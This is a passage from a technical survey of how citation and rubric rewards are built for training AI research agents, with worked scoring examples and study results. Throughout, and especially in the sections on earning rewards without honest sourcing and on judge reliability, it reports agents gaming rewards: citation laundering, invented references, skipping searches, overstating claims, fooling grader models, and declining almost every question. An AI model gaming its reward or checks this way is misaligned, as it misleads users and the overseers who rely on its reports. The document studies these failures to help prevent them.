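StepFun saw a similar problem with an earlier model, which scored 57 on ResearchRubrics. Human evaluators found that its reports piled up fragments of information instead of analysing them. A checklist encourages this because it gives credit for each point present without measuring whether the points fit together. When StepFun prompted the model for fewer lists and deeper analysis, it often stopped writing early and covered less. StepFun then changed its training data, using a model that compared pairs of reports to select better examples.

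Other risks are only plausible. The *DR Tulu* team says a negative item could suppress copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision, but does not report how often this happens. StepFun adopted its strict scoring partly to stop the model from exploiting low-quality reports. Lv and colleagues warn that noisy rubrics invite reward hacking, but do not measure it. The honest heat pump report's loss follows from the arithmetic of the reward, but these experiments did not measure how often a rubric pushes an agent to overstate.

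StepFun ran into the underlying problem when it asked strong language models to draft rubrics for its benchmark. Judges struggled with items such as whether a figure was correct because they had no reference to compare it with. The automatic scores also diverged from people's judgments, and people had to rewrite much of the material. Language models wrote StepFun's training rubrics too, so the reward may have similar faults.

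### Repeating the experiments

To settle these questions, other researchers would need to rerun the training with one part of the reward changed. The *DR Tulu* team released its code, data and prompts, which makes this possible, although the final run took about 27,000 GPU-hours over 70 days. But an exact repeat is unlikely because the rubrics depend on live search results. When the team sent 100 queries to Google twice in quick succession, an average of 7.7 of the top ten results matched, and after a week the average was 6.0.

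But the method doesn't depend on OpenAI's models. When Qwen3-8B wrote the rubrics and did the judging, the agent gained 4.4 points on average in 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 points with the GPT models. Lv and colleagues also released their code and rubric generator.

StepFun discloses much less about its reward. Its report does not name the model that writes the rubrics or the judge's teacher model, and it includes no training rubric and no formula for combining the weights. Readers can't tell whether any rubric item concerned sources, or how much such an item would have counted.

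## How is a check of each claim against its source turned into a reward?

The earliest rewards for well-supported answers were based on human judgments. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) quoted passages from web pages, people compared pairs of its answers, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) was trained on similar comparisons to support its answers with word-for-word quotes. For research agents, programs and judge models make these judgments instead.

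### From a report to a set of verdicts

A grading program splits the report into claims, decides which of them need a source, finds the text behind each citation, judges whether that text supports the claim, and combines the verdicts into a numerical reward. How each step is designed affects what the agent learns.

The easiest way to split a report into claims is to use the agent's own markup. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, the agent wraps each cited statement in tags that name its sources. The program counts each tagged span as one claim, so a span that contains three facts gets one verdict, and it treats the text outside the tags as uncited claims. A judge model could separate the facts, but that takes another call. For the reward in *Chaining the Evidence*, a model instead works from the question to list the statements that the right answer must satisfy, and the program checks only those.

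The medical agent MedAgent-R1 had to cite a source for every claim in its evidence summary. DEEPRUBRIC requires citations for only some claims, and its judge decides whether each uncited claim needs one. Numbers, research results, comparisons and attributions need a citation, but transitions, restatements of the question and summaries of cited claims do not.

The program can take the cited text from the trajectory or open the page again. The text in the trajectory is exactly what the agent read, so a citation to a document it never retrieved fails. However, the agent may have seen only a search snippet when the supporting sentence is further down the page. Opening the page again would find that sentence, but it would also credit the agent for pages it never read.

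When the program fetches pages again, it may also find dead links. If a dead link counts as a failure, the agent loses reward whenever a working site refuses the program's request. If the program leaves dead links out of the average, the agent loses no reward for citing addresses that don't work. Using an archived copy avoids the problem where one exists. The published designs in this section all use the agent's own record, so this problem doesn't arise.

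The reward also depends on how much source text the judge reads. DEEPRUBRIC's judge reads the retrieved snippets that a claim cites, joined together. The judge in *Chaining the Evidence* reads everything the agent saw from all the pages cited in its answer, up to 20 pages. A statement passes if any of those pages supports it, even if the citation beside the sentence points to a different page. This reward therefore tests whether the cited pages together support the answer, which is a weaker test than checking each citation.

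The verdict can be yes or no, a probability, or one of several grades. DEEPRUBRIC's judge uses the same three grades of support as *DR Tulu*'s. The DEEPRUBRIC judge's instructions allow partial support when the source backs more than half of a claim and contradicts a small part of it. If a report dates the Kelder Bridge closure to 2018 and the cited summary gives 2019, the sentence could still earn partial credit for what it says about the inspectors, the cables and the corrosion.

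The last step is to combine the verdicts, for example by taking their average or their minimum.

### A ten-claim report, scored

The table below applies DEEPRUBRIC's scoring to an invented report on the Kelder Bridge. As in *DR Tulu*, each claim's score is the F1 combination of its support and relevance grades.

| Claim | Citation | Support | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduces the topic | None, and none needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
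| 2. The bridge closed in 2019 | Inspection summary, which gives the year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Inspectors found corrosion | Inspection summary, which reports it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. 14,000 vehicles a day used the bridge | Traffic survey with that figure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Repairs would cost 30 million | Newspaper article with that figure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6. The corrosion was severe and irreversible | Inspection summary, which calls it severe | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
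| 7. Ferry traffic doubled after the closure | Tourist page with a timetable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Two similar bridges have closed | Identifier that matches no search result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. The county first inspected the cables in 2012 | None, but one needed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10. Sums up the cited findings | None, and none needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Claims 2 to 8 have one citation each, and four of those seven citations fully support their claims, so citation precision is 57%. Eight claims need a source and four have a fully supporting one, so citation recall is 50%.

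The average claim score is 0.67, higher than either figure, because the introduction and the summary each count as a perfect claim and the overstatement in claim 6 earns two thirds of a point. Averaging only the eight claims that need a source would give 0.58, and taking the minimum would give 0. The medical agent's gate works like a minimum, so this report would get no credit for being correct.

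DEEPRUBRIC then adds a score for how the citations look:

structure score = valid share × meaningful share × (0.7 + 0.1 × spread + 0.2 × count)

- The valid share is the proportion of identifiers that match a retrieved snippet. The report uses five different identifiers and one is invented, so this is 0.8.
- The meaningful share is the proportion of cited spans that are long enough to be real statements, which is 1 here.
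- Spread measures how evenly the citations are distributed through the text. Suppose it is 0.8.
- Count is the number of valid sources divided by six, up to a maximum of 1. Four valid sources give 0.67.

The structure score is 0.8 × 1 × (0.7 + 0.08 + 0.13) = 0.73, and the citation reward is

(0.6 × 0.67) + (0.4 × 0.73) = 0.69

The total reward mixes this with three other scores:

reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searches

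If the report satisfies 80% of its rubric and gets full marks for format and number of searches, the reward is 0.84. If the agent repaired all four faulty claims, the citation reward would rise to 0.98 and the total to 0.90, a gain of about 0.06. Satisfying one more of seven equally weighted rubric items would add 0.07. The agent therefore benefits slightly more from adding one missing point than from fixing every bad citation. The citation term matters most when the attempts in a GRPO group have similar rubric scores.

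The relevance grade can change a claim's score only when the judge's verdicts on relevance and support contradict each other. A snippet counts as relevant if it supports "some key points" of the claim, and as irrelevant only if the two are almost unrelated. Even partial support requires a snippet to back more than half of the claim, so any supporting snippet must also be relevant. A claim with no support scores 0 regardless of relevance.

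### Rubrics that carry their own evidence

DEEPRUBRIC's main innovation is in its rubric, a checklist that makes up half of the reward. DEEPRUBRIC collects the evidence first and then writes the question and checklist together, whereas *DR Tulu* starts from a question and searches for material to write the checklist.

The process starts with a topic from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia or from a collection of scientific papers. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, turns the topic into a broad question and splits it into narrower ones. For coral reefs, these might cover the causes of bleaching, how reefs recover and the effects on fishing. The program searches the collection for each new question and keeps it only if some documents help to answer it. After at most three rounds of splitting, this produces an evidence tree of about 55 questions, each linked to the documents that help to answer it.

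The model then picks about five of the narrowest questions and works back up the tree, merging them into one research question with about seven rubric items. Roughly 58% of the items are factual and come with their supporting passages. The rest test reasoning, such as whether the report compares two explanations. GPT-5.1 checked the results, revised 91.5% of them and discarded 7.9%, which left 9,064 questions.

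DEEPRUBRIC's judge has evidence to check facts against, unlike *DR Tulu*'s rubric judge. DEEPRUBRIC tested its rubrics on 750 reports by replacing three to five facts in each with plausible errors. The original report scored higher than the altered one in 93.9% of pairs with rubrics from evidence trees, compared with 86.8% with rubrics that a model wrote after searching on the finished question.

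The rubric still doesn't test grounding, because the passages come from the tree rather than the agent's own searches. Only the citation term, which has a weight of 0.2, depends on what the agent retrieved.

The finished agent cites well. The team trained Qwen3-8B on 200 example trajectories from GPT-5.1 and then with GRPO on the remaining questions. These are its citation scores on AstaBench-ScholarQA-CS2, the scientific literature benchmark:

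| Version of the 8B model | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| After supervised training | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| After 75 steps of reinforcement learning | 89.3 | 72.1 |
| After 140 steps | 91.5 | 72.2 |

Imitating 200 examples produced 30 of the 38 points gained in precision and 21 of the 32 gained in recall. Reinforcement learning added the rest. The team's experiments varied only the rubrics and never left out the citation reward, so the table can't show how much that reward contributed.

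### Credit for evidence only when the answer is right

*Chaining the Evidence* rewards the agent for documenting every step toward a short answer to a hard question. The questions depend on a chain of facts. One describes a charity that raises money for three health organizations, then a hospital, a city built of stone, a bus station, a highway and a scenic road, and asks which body took over the road in the early 1970s.

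Before training, a language model breaks each question into statements with one fact each and placeholders for the hidden names, such as "E3 is the birthplace of E4". The resulting rewards, which the authors call citation-aware rubric rewards or CaRR, take three steps to compute:

1. A judge reads the final response and fills in every name that it states explicitly. A statement with a missing name earns nothing.
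2. The judge decides whether the text from the cited pages fully supports each completed statement.
3. A program links statements that share a name and counts only those with a path to the final answer.

The reward is the share of all statements that pass. The third step is needed because a statement such as "E1 is a village in an Asian province, E2" is true of thousands of places. Without that step, an agent could satisfy the statement with any village and a good citation. When the team removed it, agents did learn to collect such unrelated matches.

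The training method, C-GRPO, adds this score to the outcome reward only for attempts with the right answer:

reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (rubric share ÷ highest rubric share in the group)

Suppose the best-documented attempt at a question satisfies 9 of 12 statements and another attempt satisfies 3. If both reach the right answer, the first earns 1.0 and the second earns 0.8. An attempt with a wrong answer earns 0.

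Whether C-GRPO discourages a shortcut depends on the other attempts at the same question. If all eight attempts are right, four thorough ones with 9 statements and four shortcuts with 3, the thorough attempts get an advantage of +1 and the shortcuts get −1, so training discourages the shortcuts. An outcome reward would give all eight an advantage of 0. If one thorough attempt and one shortcut succeed and the other six fail, the thorough attempt gets an advantage of about +2.0 and the shortcut about +1.5. Training then reinforces the shortcut strongly, though somewhat less than the thorough attempt. C-GRPO therefore discourages shortcuts mainly on questions the agent can already answer.

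The experiments used thinking versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, 2,234 training questions and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge. The table shows accuracy on four search benchmarks when the agents had 128,000 tokens of context, twice the limit during training.

| Version | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, supervised | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
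| 4B, outcome reward | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 4B, C-GRPO | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| 30B, supervised | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
| 30B, outcome reward | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| 30B, C-GRPO | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 |

With a context longer than the 64,000-token training limit, C-GRPO beat the outcome reward by an average of 8.0 points at 4B and 6.0 at 30B. At the training limit, the gains were 5.1 and 2.6 points. With the longer context, agents trained on the outcome reward did no better than the supervised model on several benchmarks. The team attributes this to the agents' habit of stopping early, which works when context is short but leaves the extra room unused when it is longer.

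On the question about the scenic road, the 30B agent trained on the outcome reward found the right body after 21 rounds. It had worked only on the last few clues, and it suggested in its reasoning that the stone city was Ottawa. The C-GRPO agent took 41 rounds, identified the city as Kingston, Ontario, and cited a page for each clue.

The team also measured shortcuts on BrowseComp questions that all three 30B agents had answered correctly. The questions contained an average of 10.1 statements.

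| 30B version | Pages cited | Statements with every name given | Also supported by cited pages | Also linked to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Outcome reward | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| C-GRPO | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The outcome reward reduced every measure. The cited pages supported about 78% of the supervised agent's statements that gave every name, and about 71% after outcome training. Chen and colleagues found a larger decline in their medical agent, using a different model in a different domain. C-GRPO reversed the decline and slightly improved on the supervised agent, but even its correct answers documented only about half of the chain. The C-GRPO team measured this with the same procedure that had supplied the reward and doesn't report how many questions the comparison covered.

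The extra credit had to be limited to right answers. When the team gave it to every attempt, the 4B agent fell below the supervised model on all four benchmarks. They explain that when few attempts in a group succeed, a well-documented wrong answer can score above the group average, so training reinforces it. The medical agent's reward also gave wrong answers credit for good citations, but its accuracy did not measurably drop. That agent already answered about 70% of its test questions correctly before reinforcement learning, so groups without a right answer may have been much rarer.

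The method needs questions that state all their conditions, which requests for reports rarely do. The 30B agent scored 42.0 on the report-writing benchmark DeepResearch Bench after C-GRPO and 39.3 after outcome training, but these published scores don't cover citations.

### One bad reference spoils the trajectory

A reward can also check references without judging any claims. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one agent to write peer reviews of computer science papers and another to write the authors' replies. Both started from the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 thinking model and could search a local index of 593,092 papers.

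A program compares each entry in the agent's reference list with the log of its searches. The title and identifier must both match a paper that a search returned. If any entry fails, the whole trajectory gets a grounding score of −1.0, no matter how many entries fail. Su and colleagues argue that a single fabricated reference ruins the credibility of a review, so averaging would be too lenient.

A separate consistency score starts at +1 if the citations in the text match the reference list and −1 if they don't, with deductions for duplicates, misnumbering and too many citations per source. The rest of the reward depends on similarity to a human review, format and the number of searches.

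In the Kelder Bridge report, this rule would catch the invented identifier in claim 8. It would miss the ferry claim, the overstatement and the missing citation, because the program never compares a sentence with its source. The rule's advantage is that it gives the same result every time.

The average grounding score for reviews rose from −0.82 before training to 0.86 after. Su and colleagues don't state the score a review gets when all its references are grounded. If it is +1, which would fit the published averages, the share of such reviews rose from about 9% to 93%. The consistency score improved sharply in the first 100 training steps, while grounding improved slowly over the whole run.

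Su and colleagues call this measure "hallucination", but it also counts real papers. A reviewer that correctly recalls a well-known paper, or refers to one that the manuscript discusses, fails unless a search also returned it. The low scores of commercial models in the same test, such as −0.46 for GPT-5.2, therefore don't show that those models invented references. The evaluation applies the same rule as the training reward. Su and colleagues still occasionally see fabricated citations and misattributed claims in the trained agents' output, and an agent could easily pass this check and still misattribute a claim.

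### Making the agent record its evidence

Splitting a finished report into claims and tracing its citations can introduce errors. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both steps by having the agent register each claim as it works. The agent analyses tables with Python code instead of searching the web, so its sources are data files and its citations are links to calculations.

The agent has two ways to make a claim. It can bind a sentence to a variable, so that the number in "Revenue grew 12.3%" comes from the code and not from the model. It can also infer a conclusion from earlier claims, but it must list those claims and explain its reasoning. The final answer consists of registered claims, each traceable to the data. Binding guarantees where a number came from, but the sentence could still describe it incorrectly, for example by reporting profit growth as revenue growth.

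The training reward has three parts, with these weights in the main experiment:

reward = 0.40 × share of code steps that ran + 0.15 × inference score + 0.35 × answer score

For the inference score, GPT-4o-mini decides whether each conclusion follows from the claims listed for it. It is instructed to penalize invented quantities, contradictions and speculative causes. If the listed claims are that sales fell in March and that a storm closed some shops that month, GPT-4o-mini should reject the conclusion that the storm caused the drop in sales. Most claim checks in this section would miss this kind of overstatement, because each underlying fact has a good source.

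A valid inference earns +1. Jin and colleagues give the penalty for an invalid one as −0.5 in their main text and −1 in their appendix. An agent that draws no inferences scores 0, so with a penalty of −0.5, drawing inferences raises its score if more than a third of them are valid. With a penalty of −1, more than half must be valid. The reward is also capped at 0.8. An agent with perfect code and a perfect answer reaches that cap even if one in three of its inferences fails, so training does not correct those failures.

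For the answer score, the judge compares the agent's claims with a reference answer if one exists. Open-ended research tasks have no reference answer, so the judge receives a summary of the evidence the agent gathered and scores the claims for relevance, depth and soundness. If the agent makes a well-written claim from memory, the summary contains no evidence for it, and the judge can mark it down. The judges in the rubric rewards of *DR Tulu* and StepFun don't receive such a summary and see only the report.

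To measure grounding, the team split each finished answer into individual facts and calculated the share that a reader could recover from the evidence the agent showed.

| Version of the 8B agent | Overall task score | Grounding rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 70.4 | 85.3% |
| Outcome-only reinforcement learning | 65.4 | 76.5% |
| Full reward | 73.7 | 87.6% |

Outcome-only training lowered the grounding rate by 9 points, which again agrees with the medical result, although here the task score fell too. The full reward improved grounding by only 2 points over supervised training, so its main benefit was preventing a decline. It is unclear which part of the reward prevented the decline, because the largest weight is on running code without errors and no version of the agent was trained with only the inference score removed.

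### The cost of checking

Jin and colleagues report that judge calls raised the cost of generating and scoring attempts to about 1.3 times that of outcome-only training. They limited the increase by batching the calls and using a small judge model. Their agent also makes relatively few inferences, and the program checks its links to data without a judge.

Checking every claim in a long report takes more calls to the judge. For the ten-claim bridge report, DEEPRUBRIC's judge would need about 16 calls for citations and 7 for the rubric. Its training run produced 71,680 reports, so if each were that long, the total would be about 1.6 million calls. The reinforcement learning run took about 750 GPU-hours. The team puts the full cost of the project at around $1,700 but doesn't give a separate cost for checking citations.

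*Chaining the Evidence* has its judge check all of a response's statements in one call. With one call each for the answer, the names and the support, its training run would need only about 160,000 calls for some 54,000 attempts. But each support call is much longer because the judge has to read text from every cited page, and a judge that reads more has more chances to miss something. The team tested this on only 164 statements, where people agreed with 95% of the judge's verdicts.

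### Did a different judge measure the result?

A test that uses the training judge, as with VERITAS, may overstate an agent's improvement. MedAgent-R1 and *DR Tulu* measured citations with a different model from the one used in training. DEEPRUBRIC used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the grader in training, but its citation figures follow the literature benchmark's official procedure, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash in the *DR Tulu* tests.

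*Chaining the Evidence* used a separate model, GPT-5-Chat, to grade accuracy, but measured support for the statements with its own reward procedure. Su and colleagues used their reward rule to measure both accuracy and support. Jin and colleagues report a grounding rate, which is a different measure from their reward, and checked how consistent their evaluation verdicts were across models.

A convincing test needs both an independent judge and a comparison run without the citation check. DEEPRUBRIC lacks the comparison run. The medical experiment has both, so it is the best evidence so far that checking claims during training improves citations, although its short summaries were easier to check than full reports.

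## How can an agent earn a citation reward without honest sourcing?

An agent can sometimes satisfy the rules of a citation reward with a citation that a careful reader would reject. Most teams look for these gaps in the rules after training, by examining the agent's output.

In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues test the reward itself. They take a logged trajectory, edit it so that it breaks one rule, and score both versions with the reward. If the edited version scores at least as high as the original, the reward has a gap that an agent could learn to exploit. The test requires no training, so developers can run it before they commit to a reward.

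### Three checks and three edits

The main audit used trajectories from Qwen3-8B on 600 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and a similar set, MuSiQue. Three checks compare the agent's record with the document collection, and none of them needs a judge model:

- **No search:** the agent answered without searching.
- **Cited but never retrieved:** the agent cited a passage that exists in the collection but that none of its searches returned. This is citation laundering.
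- **Nonexistent identifier:** the agent cited an identifier that matches nothing in the collection.

Each check has a matching edit. The first deletes every search and its results but keeps the answer and citations. The laundering edit replaces a citation with one to a real passage the agent never received. The last replaces a citation with a made-up identifier.

For the laundering edit, a program ranks passages by how many words they share with the question and the agent's answer, and keeps up to eight. It has no access to the reference answer. Liu and colleagues report the edit's success rate with the top-ranked passage and with whichever kept passage earns the highest reward. The second rate is a worst case, because an agent can't check its score before it writes. Ties count as successes.

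### What a mixed reward misses

None of the edits changes the answer, so all of them succeed under an outcome reward. Adding a small penalty for each search makes the problem worse, because a record with its searches deleted then scores higher than the honest one.

Liu and colleagues also audited a mixed reward of the kind that developers use for search agents:

reward = 1.15 × answer quality + 1.05 × grounding + 0.30 × output rules − 0.04 × tool cost − 0.80 × invalid actions − 0.55 × warning flags − 0.004 × length

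The warning-flag term is the share of seven flags that the trajectory raises, including flags for invented citations and for citing passages the agent never retrieved. Under this reward, deleting the searches or inventing an identifier lowered the score on all 593 questions where the team could test every edit cleanly. With zero successes in 593 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.50%, the 95% upper bound given by 1 − 0.05^(1/593).

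Laundering succeeded in 4.30% of cases when the edit used the top-ranked passage and in 6.66% when it used the best of eight. One weakness is that the never-retrieved flag alone lowers the reward by only 0.55 ÷ 7, or about 0.08 points. Most laundered records still lost reward, by 0.49 points on average, but one gained 0.81. The reward depends on the benchmark's list of supporting passages, so a laundered citation can probably gain when it lands on a listed passage that the agent never found.

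The worst-case rate depends on how many replacements the program tries. With a standard keyword ranking, it was 4.38% when the program tried one candidate passage and 13.74% when it tried sixteen. The gap also appeared in HotpotQA trajectories from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. Their worst-case rates ranged from 10.6% to 19.6%.

The team then subtracted a further 1.2 points whenever the agent cited a passage it had not retrieved. After that, no laundering edit succeeded in the main audit (upper bound 0.50%) or on any of the four models. They also tried all eight combinations of the three checks. Laundering fell to zero in every combination that included the check for unretrieved passages, and the worst case stayed at 6.66% in the rest.

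A penalty of 1.2 outweighs the largest gain from laundering in the main audit, which was 0.81. With a penalty of 0.6, 3.2% of the edits still succeeded. A developer could set the penalty above the largest gain in the logs, although new trajectories might contain a larger one.

### Why more penalties did worse

A stricter reward combined all three checks with penalties for answering without citations, repeating a query, searching too much, and citing a passage missing from the benchmark's list of supporting passages. Laundered records lost an average of 2.13 points under this reward, compared with 1.69 under the single added check. However, the worst-case success rate was 3.37% under the stricter reward and zero under the single check.

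In one MuSiQue trajectory, the agent had cited a passage that was not on the benchmark's list, so it already had a penalty of 0.8 under the strict reward. The table shows how the reward changes when the program replaces that citation with a real passage the agent never retrieved.

| Change in reward from laundering | Mixed reward | With the never-retrieved penalty | Strict reward |
|---|---|---|---|
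| Gain under the original terms | +0.81 | +0.81 | +0.81 |
| New penalty for a passage never retrieved | none | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Old penalty for an unlisted passage, now gone | none | none | +0.80 |
| Total | +0.81 | −0.39 | +0.41 |

Laundering triggers one penalty but removes another, and the net effect is a higher reward. Among trajectories that already had the unlisted-passage penalty, the worst-case success rate was 13.92%, compared with 0.22% among the rest. An added penalty therefore helps reliably only if an agent can never remove it by breaking the rule. The never-retrieved check meets this condition for any trajectory whose citations all came from its own searches.

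The strict reward also penalized about a quarter of the trajectories that followed the basic rules on searching and citing, mainly because it treats the benchmark's list of supporting passages as complete.

How a reward counts faults can also weaken its penalties. Chen and colleagues' medical gate and Su and colleagues' peer-review rule penalise ten faults no more than one. The reward in *DR Tulu* counts every invalid identifier, but valid ones dilute the penalty. One invalid identifier out of two lowers the citation reward by at least 0.20, whereas one out of ten can lower it by as little as 0.04.

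### Training with the repaired reward

Liu and colleagues then trained two agents with GRPO, one on the mixed reward and one on the same reward with the extra 1.2-point penalty. Both runs started from the same checkpoint and used the same random seed and question order. Each stopped after about 5 million generated tokens and 58,368 trajectories. The table gives the penalty's effect on 256 new questions from each of the three benchmarks, averaged across the benchmarks.

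| Measure | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | +2.02 | +0.46 to +3.56 |
| Support recall | +1.46 | +0.33 to +2.64 |
| Unsupported citations | −1.69 | −3.39 to −0.13 |
| Exact-match accuracy | +1.43 | −0.39 to +3.26 |

The team had decided in advance that the penalty should not lower accuracy by more than 2 points on any benchmark, and required the lower end of each interval to stay above −2. HotpotQA passed, and 2WikiMultiHopQA passed narrowly, with a lower end of −1.95. MuSiQue failed, with an estimate of −0.78 and a lower end of −3.52, so the data can't rule out a loss of more than 2 points there, though they don't establish that accuracy fell.

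The penalty did not reduce citation laundering, because the agent trained without it laundered no citations in 768 answers generated by choosing the most probable word at each step, or in 3,072 sampled answers. The agent trained with the penalty laundered citations in one of 768 and six of 3,072 answers, respectively, too few to conclude that the penalty made laundering more common.

During training, the check triggered in 18 of the 58,368 trajectories (0.03%). Those 18 belonged to seven of about 7,300 groups, and in two of the seven the penalty had no effect on GRPO's advantages. A penalty changes the advantages only if it affects some attempts in a group more than others. If one attempt in eight launders a citation, the 1.2-point penalty lowers its reward by 1.05 points relative to the group mean and raises each of the others by 0.15. If all eight do it, the mean also falls by 1.2 points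 and the advantages stay the same.

Liu and colleagues explain both cancelled groups this way. However, 18 trajectories can't fill two groups of eight and still leave at least one for each of the other five groups, so at least one cancellation must have another cause. That cause could be dividing by the standard deviation. If seven attempts tie and the eighth already scores lower, penalizing the eighth leaves all eight advantages unchanged.

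Five altered groups seem unlikely to have improved citation precision by 2 points directly. But once one update differs, the two models generate different attempts and their training diverges. The improvement may come from that divergence rather than from anything the model learned from the penalty. The team ran each version only once, so the intervals reflect variation between test questions, not between training runs.

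### A gap in the reward and a habit in the agent

The audit measures how a reward ranks two records. Whether an agent produces the dishonest record depends on the model and its environment, so a developer who finds a gap offline still has to count how often the check triggers in training and then measure the finished agent's behaviour on new questions.

Laundering was probably so rare here because the agent cites passages by identifier and learns an identifier when a search returns the passage. To launder a citation, it would have to guess a valid identifier. A model that cites papers by title can launder citations from memory, which may partly explain why the peer-review agents from Su and colleagues so often listed references that no search had returned. A retrieval check probably matters more where sources have names a model can remember.

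Some environments can rule out invented citations without penalizing them. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to find the paper that a passage of scientific text cites. The agent must choose its final answer from papers it has retrieved from the scholarly index Semantic Scholar, so it cannot cite an invented paper or one it never found. It can still choose the wrong paper, so the reward only has to check whether it chose the right one. Extending this to a long report would mean restricting every citation to retrieved papers.

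Even a perfect check that an agent retrieved its cited sources doesn't test whether those sources support its claims. It also can't detect post-rationalization, where the agent decides on a claim first and then finds a source to cite for it. Detecting that requires something like the planted-words test from *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*.

### Shortcuts that appeared in training

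Some other shortcuts have appeared without anyone constructing them. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes training Qwen3.6-27B to answer customer-support questions with a reward similar to those for cited reports. The reward was an F1 score that combined the share of claims supported by the agent's retrieved evidence with coverage of verified claims from a human operator's reply. In early runs, the agent nearly stopped consulting its knowledge base and answered from patterns it had memorized.

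To counter this, the team added a bonus of 0.2 × precision × the share of relevant knowledge-base sections the agent retrieved. The share of text answers that GPT-5.5 flagged for unsupported or rule-breaking statements fell from 32.5% to 26.7%, though the agent also answered fewer requests. Doubling the bonus weight raised the flagged share to 30.7%.

Stoianov and colleagues suspect the cap on the reward, which can't exceed 1, is the problem. Suppose 90% of the agent's claims have support and it retrieved every relevant section. With a weight of 0.2, it reaches the cap once it covers about three quarters of the operator's verified claims. With a weight of 0.4, it reaches the cap at about half, after which better answers earn nothing more. *OpenReward* (2025), which trained a judge model that can use search tools, found a similar tension. Rewarding tool use regardless of the verdict led to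 too much searching, and rewarding only the verdict led to too little.

GPT-5.1, a released model, used its browser as a calculator, which is similar to the tool-call hacking that Ma and colleagues described. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured this "calculator hacking" in a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, and found it in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns of the ChatGPT traffic they studied.

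Williams and colleagues had also tried to predict the rate by having the model answer recorded conversations from an earlier release, but this predicted only 1.7 per 100,000. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. Offline tests can therefore underestimate how often agents take a shortcut, as well as reveal one that agents seldom take.

Other rewards guard against faults that their designers expected. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, deduct points for redundant citations so that an agent can't gain by citing everything it retrieved, and Su and colleagues penalize reviews with more than 3.5 citations per source. Neither team reports that an agent tried to gain reward by over-citing. Zhang and colleagues did see another shortcut. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B without first showing it example trajectories, a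 reward of just 0.05 for declining to answer led it to decline 99.9% of the time.

The table lists the main ways an agent can earn a citation reward without honest sourcing, whether each has appeared outside an offline test, and a check that can catch it.

| Shortcut | Check that can catch it | Where it has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Answering without searching | Count the searches | In training, in *MultiAgent-OPD*, and nearly so in the support agent from Stoianov and colleagues |
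| Searching but ignoring the results | Change the results and see whether the answer changes | In a trained agent that Ma and colleagues tested, and in a released OpenAI model |
| Citing a source that doesn't exist | Look up the identifier | In released systems, but nobody has traced it to a particular reward |
| Citing a real source the agent never retrieved | Compare the citations with the search log | Mostly in offline edits; in 18 of 58,368 training trajectories |
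| Citing a retrieved source that doesn't support the claim | Have a judge model read the passage | In the medical agent that Chen and colleagues trained for correct answers |
| Citing many sources for one claim | Penalize redundant citations | No reported case in training |
| Writing from memory, then citing a passage that agrees | Plant the claim's words in another passage and see whether the citation moves | In trained search agents, mostly at about the same rate as in their base model |
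| Making few claims or declining to answer | Measure coverage | In training, by Zhang and colleagues |

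## How reliable are the models that grade citations and reports?

A grading error that does little harm in evaluation can do a lot of harm in training. Suppose a judge always accepts sentences that present a suspicion as a finding, and such sentences make up 2% of the claims in two agents' reports. Both agents score up to 2 points too high, but the judge still ranks them correctly. If developers use the same judge as a reward, an attempt loses no points for overstated sentences and gains points whenever a bolder sentence also satisfies a rubric item. GRPO then makes overstated sentences more common, and after enough training they could make up a fifth of all claims.

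A judge model's measured accuracy applies only to the mix of claims in the test, and training an agent against the judge shifts that mix towards claims the judge gets wrong. If the judge also rejects fair paraphrases, the agent could learn to copy its sources word for word.

### Which errors an agent finds

A judge may have many weaknesses, and an agent may find only one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems, with a judge model comparing each answer to the correct one as the only reward. Such judges sometimes accept responses that contain no mathematics, such as stray symbols, bare assertions of correctness or text addressed to the grader. The team sorted these responses into 14 types and calculated the exposure of each:

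exposure = answers per training step × share of answers of this type × share of these that the judge accepts

Each training step produced 256 answers. If 4% are of one type and the judge accepts 60% of those, that type's exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.6 = 6.1 rewarded answers per step. A type that makes up only 1% of answers has an exposure of 2.3, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The model should therefore exploit the more common type first, even though the rarer one fools the judge more often.

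The untrained model gave such answers only 19 times in 174,760, so the team planted them in a short round of supervised training, at rates of 0.3% to 4% per type. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the type it exploited first had the highest exposure. That type had the highest acceptance rate in 6 of those runs and was the most common in only 2. In all six further runs with two planted types, the model again first exploited the type with the higher exposure.

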